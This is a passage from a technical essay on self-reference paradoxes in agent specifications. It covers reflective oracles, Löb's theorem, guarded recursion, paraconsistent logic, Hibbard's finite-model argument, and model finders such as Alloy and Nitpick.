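where u₁ and u₀ are the expected utilities of actions 1 and 0, each between 0 and 1. It asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½, takes action 1 if the answer is 1, and otherwise takes action 0. If the utilities are equal, the oracle may choose at random, which does no harm.

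In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let Ann and Bob choose it with probabilities a and b. Heads is worth b to Ann and tails 1 − b, so her machine outputs 1 with probability b. Bob's machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If b were above ½, Ann would always choose heads. Bob would then always choose tails, so b would be 0. If b were below ½, Ann would always choose tails and Bob heads, so b would be 1. So b must be ½, and by the same reasoning so must a. Each player makes one query and stops, so neither simulates the other forever.

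Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Every Nash equilibrium also corresponds to some reflective oracle. So if two robots meet in a corridor and each can pass on its left or right, their shared oracle determines which side they use.

These agents still need a separate account of what would happen if they took each action. *Embedded Agency* shows why self-knowledge is not enough, using an agent that can take $5 or $10 and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. The agent takes the $5 if it proves that if it takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing. Otherwise it takes the $10. If such a proof exists, the agent will take the $5, and the claim about the $10 is then true because its condition is false. By Löb's theorem, such a proof does exist, so with enough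 time the agent makes the worse choice even though its specification is consistent.

Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles for agents that have to learn how others behave. Such an agent starts with probabilities for the strategies in some class. In infinitely repeated games, agents that best respond to what they learn approach a Nash equilibrium if each gives some probability to the strategies the others use, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. But the best response to a class is often too complex to belong to it. For example, one class for the repeated prisoner's dilemma contains strategies that cooperate until a fixed time, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best responses belong to this class, but if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, some no longer do.

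The class of strategies that a program can compute with a reflective oracle contains all ordinary computable strategies. It also contains best responses for an agent that is uncertain which strategies in the class its opponents use. An agent can therefore treat its opponents as the same kind of agent as itself.

Agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth may still fail to approach an equilibrium if they don't know the game. Suppose each agent is nearly convinced that it would forfeit all future rewards by leaving its current routine. In matching pennies, Ann may then repeat heads, heads, tails forever while Bob always plays heads. Ann wins two thirds of the rounds, and Bob never finds out that he could do better. Leike and colleagues avoid this with *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts as if it were true for a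 while, and then picks again. The random choices make the agents explore enough to approach an equilibrium.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, find that the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove its solution for agents that know the game and choose best responses without extra exploration. They supply the proof and show that these agents needn't know that their opponents reason the same way. They also give the oracle types to separate actions from observations, not to keep agents apart from what they reason about. With these types, when a program might not halt, the oracle assigns the missing probability to outputs of the right kind.

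Wyeth and colleagues' results also cover Self-AIXI, an agent that chooses its next action by predicting its own later actions, without planning them. Its predictions can succeed only if its strategy belongs to the class of strategies it considers possible. Earlier work assumed this, and they construct a class for which it is true.

Wyeth and colleagues explain why known impossibility theorems about learning in games don't apply. One theorem requires every random strategy in the class to have a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions to which the random one gives at least some minimum probability. With the oracle, this condition fails by a diagonal argument. If the programs are numbered, a strategy can ask the oracle about program t at step t and then do the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class will then at some step take an action that this strategy never takes.

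Another theorem concerns games in which a small random real number is added to each payoff. Two actions then almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players don't randomize, and they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class contains only countably many games, which excludes arbitrary real payoffs. This reply is valid, but it shows how much depends on actions having exactly equal value.

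Wyeth and colleagues admit that it is difficult to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. The assumption is plausible for an agent that predicts itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture. But two competing firms that build their agents separately would have no reason to approximate the same oracle, and their robots might keep blocking each other in the corridor.

### A type of agents that are their own policies

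Lean rejects a type of agents in which every condition on agents is some agent's policy. The programming language Haskell accepts one:

```
newtype Agent = Mk { ans :: Agent -> Bool }
h = Mk (\a -> not (ans a a))
```

The agent `h` answers the opposite of what each agent answers about itself. Evaluating `ans h h` leads to `not (ans h h)`, then to `not (not (ans h h))`, and so on. The program never returns an answer, so no contradiction arises.

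Dana Scott found a mathematical model for such types in 1969. It adds a third value, ⊥, for "no answer". The three values form a *domain*, a collection ordered by information, in which ⊥ is below "yes" and "no", and neither of those is below the other. The model admits only *continuous* functions. Giving such a function a more informative input never removes or reverses an answer, and each answer depends on only a finite amount of information about the input.

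We can build the agents in stages, starting with a single agent that never answers. The three possible policies towards this agent are "yes", "no" and ⊥, and we treat these as three new agents. Of the 27 functions from these agents to the three answers, only 11 are continuous. Nine of them give ⊥ for the agent that never answers and any answer for each of the other two. Of the remaining two, one always answers "yes" and the other always answers "no". Repeating this process and taking a suitable limit gives a domain in which the agents correspond exactly to the continuous policies towards agents.

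Cantor's theorem doesn't rule this out, because most functions are not continuous. Negation is continuous, but it maps ⊥ to ⊥, so ans h h is ⊥. A revenge policy would answer "yes" about agents that never answer about themselves and "no" about all others. This policy is not continuous, because its "yes" would have to change to "no" once an agent answered. No program could carry it out either, since the program would have to detect that a computation will never end.

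An author gives up the guarantee that every question has an answer. The types are also unsuitable for proofs, because they allow the endless computations that Lean's checks exclude. Haskell doesn't need those checks because it is designed only for running programs.

### Self-reference one step later

*Guarded recursion* lets a type refer to itself without allowing endless computations. Hiroshi Nakano introduced the basic idea in 2000. Each type A has a corresponding type ▷A, whose elements will be elements of A one step later. Something available now is also available later, so A can be turned into ▷A, but there is no general way to turn ▷A into A. A recursive definition of an element of A may use that element only as a member of ▷A.

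Let an agent answer "yes" or "no" at every step, forever, and define

Agent = ▷Agent → Answers.

An element of Answers consists of one answer now and the remaining answers later. The following agent h is well typed. Asked about any agent a, h answers "yes" at the first step, and at each later step it gives the opposite of what a answered about itself one step before. Asked about itself, h therefore alternates between "yes" and "no". A version of h that reversed its *current* answer would be ill-typed, because it would need now an answer that is available only later. These types permit self-reference but require each self-referential loop to include a delay.

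In the corresponding logic, ▷φ means that φ holds one step later. A sentence S can be equivalent to ¬▷S. If S holds now, it also holds later, which contradicts ¬▷S, so S is false. Then ▷S can't be false, but this isn't a contradiction because ▷S doesn't imply S.

The logic has the rule that if ▷φ implies φ, then φ holds. This is Löb's theorem with ▷ in place of □, so again an author can't assume that ▷φ implies φ for every φ. The logic must also drop excluded middle. Let F be a false sentence. If ▷F were false, it would imply F, and F would follow by the rule. So ▷F is not false, and with excluded middle it would be true. Every sentence would then hold one step later, and ▷ would be useless.

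### Circular sets and tolerated contradictions

Ann and Bob's beliefs about each other can also be circular in a more literal sense. Standard set theory has an axiom of foundation, which excludes endless descending chains of members. *Non-well-founded* set theory replaces it with an axiom that allows such chains. Peter Aczel's version provides exactly one solution for equations such as

a = (Ann, {b}), b = (Bob, {a}).

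Here a is a state in which Ann considers only b possible, and b is a state in which Bob considers only a possible. Each state contains the other, so the specification doesn't need separate relations to record who considers what possible.

*Some non-classical approaches to the Brandenburger–Keisler paradox* (Baskent, 2015) presents models that solve the two-agent paradox, some using non-well-founded (circular) sets and others using paraconsistent logic. Circular sets can't solve it by themselves, because the original impossibility proof applies classical logic to two relations between states and never uses the axiom of foundation. The theorem still holds when the states are circular sets, unless one also changes the logic, the meaning of "believes" or "assumes", or the beliefs the model must contain.

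Paraconsistent logic can make a paradoxical statement about two players' beliefs satisfiable. In Graham Priest's version, a sentence can be true, false or both, and one may assert it if it is at least true. If a sentence is both, so is its negation. Suppose D is the condition that Bob rules out Ann's state in every state of his that she considers possible. No two players can satisfy the statement "Ann believes that Bob assumes D" in classical logic, but in Priest's logic a single state for each player is enough to satisfy it.

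Suppose it is true and not false that Ann considers Bob's state possible, and both true and false that Bob considers hers possible. Then D is both true and false of Ann's state. The claim that Bob assumes D is also both true and false, because it compares two conditions that are each both true and false. The claim that Ann believes Bob assumes D is therefore both true and false too, and we may assert it. This agrees with Abramsky and Zvesper's version of the argument, in which such a belief gives every operation a fixed point, and the fixed point of negation is now the value "both true and false".

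An author who accepts this loses a common form of inference. Suppose a specification states that Bob rules out Ann's state or an alarm sounds. In this model, the statement is at least true even if no alarm sounds, because Bob does rule out her state. It is also at least true that he doesn't. So we can't infer from these two statements that the alarm sounds. An agent that acts on the specification also needs a rule for what to do when "permitted" is both true and false.

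If that rule uses a predicate for "true and not also false", it can bring the paradox back. Consider the operation that makes a sentence false if it is true or both true and false, and true if it is only false. This operation has no fixed point among the three values. If D could be defined with it in place of negation, Ann could not have the belief.

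## Whether the paradoxes touch agents that are finite programs

Some computer scientists argue that no agent anyone builds could be affected by the paradoxes, so restricting the language, the existence axioms or the logic is wasted effort. A real agent is a program on a machine with a fixed amount of memory, and a contradictory description of a program that controls a dam doesn't make it both open the gates and keep them shut. These computer scientists conclude that specifications should describe agents in equally finite terms, so that calculation can in principle settle every question about them.

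### A theory with a finite model

*Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (Hibbard, 2014) starts from a physics estimate that the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information. An agent in such a universe can observe, remember and do only finitely many different things. If we limit the size of the environment, there are finitely many possible programs, histories, utility functions and policies, so a theory about them can have a finite model.

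Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, explains why such a theory is safe. His method is easy to apply to the three agents p, q and r from the beginning. For them, "every agent assists at least one agent" means the same as

(A(p,p) ∨ A(p,q) ∨ A(p,r)) ∧ (A(q,p) ∨ A(q,q) ∨ A(q,r)) ∧ (A(r,p) ∨ A(r,q) ∨ A(r,r)).

Looking up nine entries in the table shows that this is true. We can remove the quantifiers from any other sentence in the same way and work out its truth value. Each sentence is either true or false, not both, so the theory of the true sentences is consistent. It is also complete, since for each sentence it contains either that sentence or its negation, and a program can decide which. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no theory that includes arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list is both consistent and complete, so this theory does not include arithmetic.

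Hibbard concludes that an agent doesn't need arithmetic to reason about its successors and can therefore avoid the Löbian obstacle. Gödel's second theorem concerns a sentence about all proofs, which are coded as numbers, and a finite domain has too few numbers to code them all. Hibbard looked for a counterpart of the theorem for finite domains and found none. His agent may still study arithmetic if someone asks it to, but doesn't rely on arithmetic to choose its actions.

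This argument shows that a theory is consistent if its axioms are true in the finite model, but it does not cover every theory about finitely many agents. For example, the sentence "some agent assists exactly those agents that do not assist themselves" becomes, for p, q and r, a disjunction of three parts, one containing A(p,p) ↔ ¬A(p,p) and the others containing the same contradiction for q and r. The sentence is therefore false, and adding it as an axiom makes the specification contradictory, however small the agents are.

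Another existence axiom, "every policy belongs to some agent," is false in Hibbard's model because nearly all policies belong to no program. If the universe has n possible states, he allows at most n programs. A policy chooses an action for each possible history, so with up to n actions and h histories there can be as many as nʰ policies. His collections are also far too large to list, so an author has to describe them with equations and procedures, which Hibbard acknowledges someone must verify. As in Lean, an author can safely add definitions but may add a false axiom.

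### What an agent can afford to calculate

An agent with 50 bytes (400 bits) of memory has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Removing the quantifier from a statement about all of them would produce more parts than the universe has bits. Hibbard accepts that an agent will often lack the resources to remove quantifiers and will have to search for ordinary proofs instead. If its axioms hold in the finite model, it will never prove a contradiction, but it may fail to prove many truths. He considers these limits on memory and speed, and mistakes in the agent's model of its environment, more serious than the problems of arithmetic.

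For the dam program, enough calculation would now settle whether "Whatever the new version proves safe is safe" is true. But the program can't do that much calculation, and it can't work out every decision of a faster successor in advance. Hibbard's argument shows that approving the successor isn't impossible in principle, but not that there is a proof short enough for the program to find.

People who verify software make a related argument. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Verification often succeeds anyway, because nobody needs an answer for every program. Suppose the water behind the dam can be at any height. A verifier can sort the heights into "low", "middle", "high" and "overflowing", and draw an arrow from one range to another if the water could pass directly from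 the first to the second while the program controls the gates. If no path of arrows leads from "low" to "overflowing", a dam that starts with low water is safe. An unnecessary arrow may cause a false alarm but can't hide a real danger. A designer can also choose programs that are easy to verify and reject the rest, even if some of the rejected programs are safe.

This is a good answer to worries about undecidability, but the Löbian obstacle is a different problem. It is acceptable for the dam program to reject some safe successors. However, it has no general reason to trust a successor's proofs, and therefore none to approve even a copy of itself. It can do without such a reason if it can work out from the successor's code what the successor will do. Analyzing the code helps much less if the successor will write another program, and that program another, because the later code doesn't exist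 yet.

### Russell's agent with a time limit

The agent that caused Russell's contradiction is easy to write as a program:

```
def h(a):
    return not run(a, a)
```

Here `run(a, b)` runs program a with the text of program b as its input. So h predicts what a answers about itself by running a, then answers the opposite. Given its own text, h never answers, like its Haskell version, so it causes no contradiction.

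A time limit guarantees an answer:

```
def h(a):
    answer = run(a, a, limit=1000)
    if answer == "yes":
        return "no"
    return "yes"
```

Now `run` stops after 1,000 steps and returns nothing if a hasn't answered by then. Suppose h is run on itself and answers within 1,000 steps. Then the run inside h would obtain that answer, and h would return the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So h needs more than 1,000 steps, the run inside it returns nothing, and h answers "yes". This isn't a contradiction, because h is only guaranteed to contradict programs that answer within 1,000 steps, and it isn't one of them.

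No reimplementation of h can always finish within 1,000 steps. Suppose a program f always answered within 1,000 steps and gave the same answer as h for every program. Given f as input, h would run f on f's own text and return the opposite of f's answer. The two would then give different answers for f, which contradicts the assumption.

Running time therefore acts as a level. If simulating one step of another program takes ten steps, h needs a little over 10,000 steps to predict any program that answers about itself within 1,000 steps. A program that predicts those with h's running time needs a little over 100,000 steps, and so on without end. Unlike a type, this level doesn't forbid any expression. h can be applied to itself and gives an answer, and its level doesn't have to be assigned in advance.

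The limit is also less strict than a type because it applies only to predicting *every* program in a class. A program that counts to a million and then answers "yes" takes far more than 1,000 steps, but a predictor can work out its answer by briefly examining its code.

A specification can still ignore these levels. Suppose one axiom requires every agent to answer every question within 1,000 steps, and another requires there to be an agent whose answer about each agent is the opposite of that agent's answer about itself. The two axioms contradict each other, although they describe only programs that halt.

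### Memory as a level

Memory sets a similar limit. An agent with k bits of memory has 2ᵏ possible states. To store one bit about each state of another k-bit agent, such as whether that agent would open the gates in that state, it needs 2ᵏ bits, which is always more than k. For a 3-bit agent, the table takes 8 bits. An 8-bit agent can just hold it, but a table about 8-bit agents takes 256 bits, and a table about 256-bit agents takes 2²⁵⁶. Each level of memory is exponentially larger than the one below it, whereas the running times in the example grew only tenfold per level.

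An agent can use a rule about another agent, such as "it opens the gates if its first bit is 1", instead of a table. But if the agent has 3 bits and its answers depend only on its state and the question, its 8 states give at most 8 different sets of answers. There are 2⁸ = 256 tables that give a yes or no for each of the 8 states of another 3-bit agent. By Cantor's argument, no state produces the table that contains, for each state s, the opposite of what an agent in state s would answer about s.

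These limits matter for an agent deciding whether to buy more hardware, since it can't first calculate everything it would do with it. Hibbard's *self-modeling agent* instead records how well its past decisions turned out and learns to predict the benefit of greater resources. He compares this to predicting a chess program's rating from how many moves ahead it searches. A correspondent quoted in *Self modeling and motivated value selection* makes the same point, that a model much too small to simulate the world might still estimate how much extra hardware would help.

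Although this agent is finite, its design can contain a circular definition. Hibbard wants to define the utility function in terms of the agent's model of its environment, but the agent chooses that model partly to fit the recorded values, which depend on the utility function. He breaks the circle by defining the utility function with the model from an earlier time step. The time steps then serve as the levels, much as they did in Davis's models of communication.

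### Searching for a finite model

An author can use finiteness without making any assumptions about the universe. A *model finder* searches automatically for a small model of a specification, and if it finds one, the specification is consistent. Alloy, a language for describing software designs, comes with such a tool. The specification of the three agents needs three lines:

```
sig Agent { assists: set Agent }
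fact { all a: Agent | some a.assists }
run { some Agent } for 3
```

The first line introduces agents and the relation between them, and the second is the axiom that everybody assists somebody. The third is a command to find a model with one to three agents. Without "some Agent", the tool could return a model with no agents, where the axiom is trivially true.

Practical Alloy, an online guide, explains that the tool turns "all" into a conjunction. Hibbard does the same. Each possible fact, such as "p assists q", becomes a variable that is true or false. Three agents need nine variables, which allow 512 tables, and five agents need 25, which allow more than 33 million. A solver searches for a combination that satisfies the axioms, usually without trying every one. If it finds one, anyone can check the model by hand instead of trusting the solver.

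A failed search is harder to interpret. Practical Alloy's *Structural modeling* recommends running an empty command as a first test and concludes that the assumptions are inconsistent if no model appears. But a failed search shows only that there is no model up to the size searched. Alloy itself reports that the predicate "may be inconsistent", as an exercise in Rose-Hulman's *CSSE 373* shows.

A course example from the University of Iowa shows the difference. The specification requires at least three undergraduates and a graduate student who teaches. That makes at least four students, so the search finds nothing at the default limit of three, and the example raises the limit to four.

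Nitpick does the same job for higher-order logic in the proof assistant Isabelle. It is mainly used to find counterexamples to supposed theorems. Blanchette and Nipkow report in *Nitpick* that the tool tries different sizes for each basic type and eventually finds a counterexample if a finite one exists, unless it runs out of time or memory. Memory can run out quickly, because five agents have 2⁵ = 32 properties, and those properties have 2³² (more than four billion) properties of their own.

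Nitpick can also look for a model of an author's axioms. In a mailing-list discussion with Hansen, the axioms connect the living room to the kitchen and make connections reflexive and transitive. They are consistent, but they allow a connection to the bedroom. Hansen points out that he would need another axiom to make all unlisted connections false. Finding a model therefore shows that the axioms are consistent, but the model may still contain something the author meant to exclude.

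### When every model is infinite

Suppose a specification requires that every agent builds at least one agent and that no agent is its own descendant. In a finite model, if we keep moving from an agent to one it built, we eventually return to an earlier agent, which is then its own descendant. So the specification has no finite model, and a model finder fails at every finite size. The specification is still consistent, because it holds when the agents are the natural numbers and each number n builds n + 1.

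*Relational Analysis of Algebraic Datatypes* (Kuncak and Jackson, 2005) describes this problem for lists in Alloy. Its *generator axiom* states that for any item and any list, there is a list that begins with the item and continues with the original list. This axiom and the axiom that no list contains itself together have only infinite models.

If the author omits the generator axiom, Alloy wrongly refutes the claim that one can always add an item to a list. Its counterexample is a world where the empty list is the only list. If the author includes the axiom, no finite model remains to serve as a counterexample to anything, so even the claim that there is only one item passes the check. To a finite tool, a consistent specification without finite models looks exactly like a contradictory one:

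| Specification | Its models | Result of a finite search |
|---|---|---|
| every agent assists somebody | some finite, some infinite | a model |
| every agent builds an agent, and none is its own descendant | only infinite | nothing |
| some agent assists exactly those that don't assist themselves | none | nothing |

Kuncak and Jackson omit the generator axiom and check only claims for which the omission makes no difference. Roughly, these are claims that require a list to exist only when it is part of a list already mentioned. An example is "Every nonempty list comes from adding an item to one of its sublists."

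Nitpick has the same difficulty with the natural numbers. It keeps the numbers below some limit and treats larger ones as undefined, so a claim about every number can fail the check but usually can't pass it. Nitpick marks counterexamples that result from cutting off an infinite range as "potential".

Searching systematically for both a contradiction and a finite model doesn't always settle whether a first-order specification is consistent. The search eventually finds either one if it exists, but if the specification is consistent and has only infinite models, the search runs forever. The author then has to describe an infinite model and prove that the axioms hold in it.

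### Successors and opponents without a bound

Hibbard could reply that no real series of agents is infinite. A specification in which every agent builds another until the memory runs out does have finite models. But a designer rarely knows the right limit, and wants a guarantee for every successor or every possible opponent, however large. A theorem that holds for every limit covers infinitely many cases, and proving it usually takes induction on the natural numbers, so the designer usually needs arithmetic even if each agent could do without it.

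Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, argue that the difficulties of self-modifying agents extend beyond their own logical model. In that model, simple approaches either produce the Löbian obstacle or allow the *procrastination paradox*, in which an agent puts off an important task forever. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button but may wait if it can prove that someone will press it later. If it trusts its successor's proofs, it can argue that the successor will either press the button or prove that someone will press it later still. Either way someone presses it, so the agent waits. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

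A last time step removes the error. The last agent can't wait, so it presses the button, as every earlier agent correctly expected. But if the last step comes at the end of the trillion years that Hibbard uses in his estimates, the button stays unpressed for nearly all that time. A finite model makes the agents' reasoning sound, but a useful guarantee also requires someone to choose a deadline.

Hibbard's argument thus covers specifications whose axioms are true of a fixed, finite collection of agents. The argument from program analysis covers particular programs whose code is available and simple enough to follow. Neither covers an existence axiom for an unbounded class of agents. The consistency of such an axiom can depend on the order of its quantifiers. "For every time limit, some agent predicts all programs that answer within it" is true if agents may take as long as they need. "Some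 agent predicts all agents that always answer" is contradictory if the predictor itself always answers and the class includes, for every such predictor, an agent that requests its predictions and does the opposite. Reflective oracles avoid the contradiction by letting the prediction be random, but no finite program can compute one exactly.
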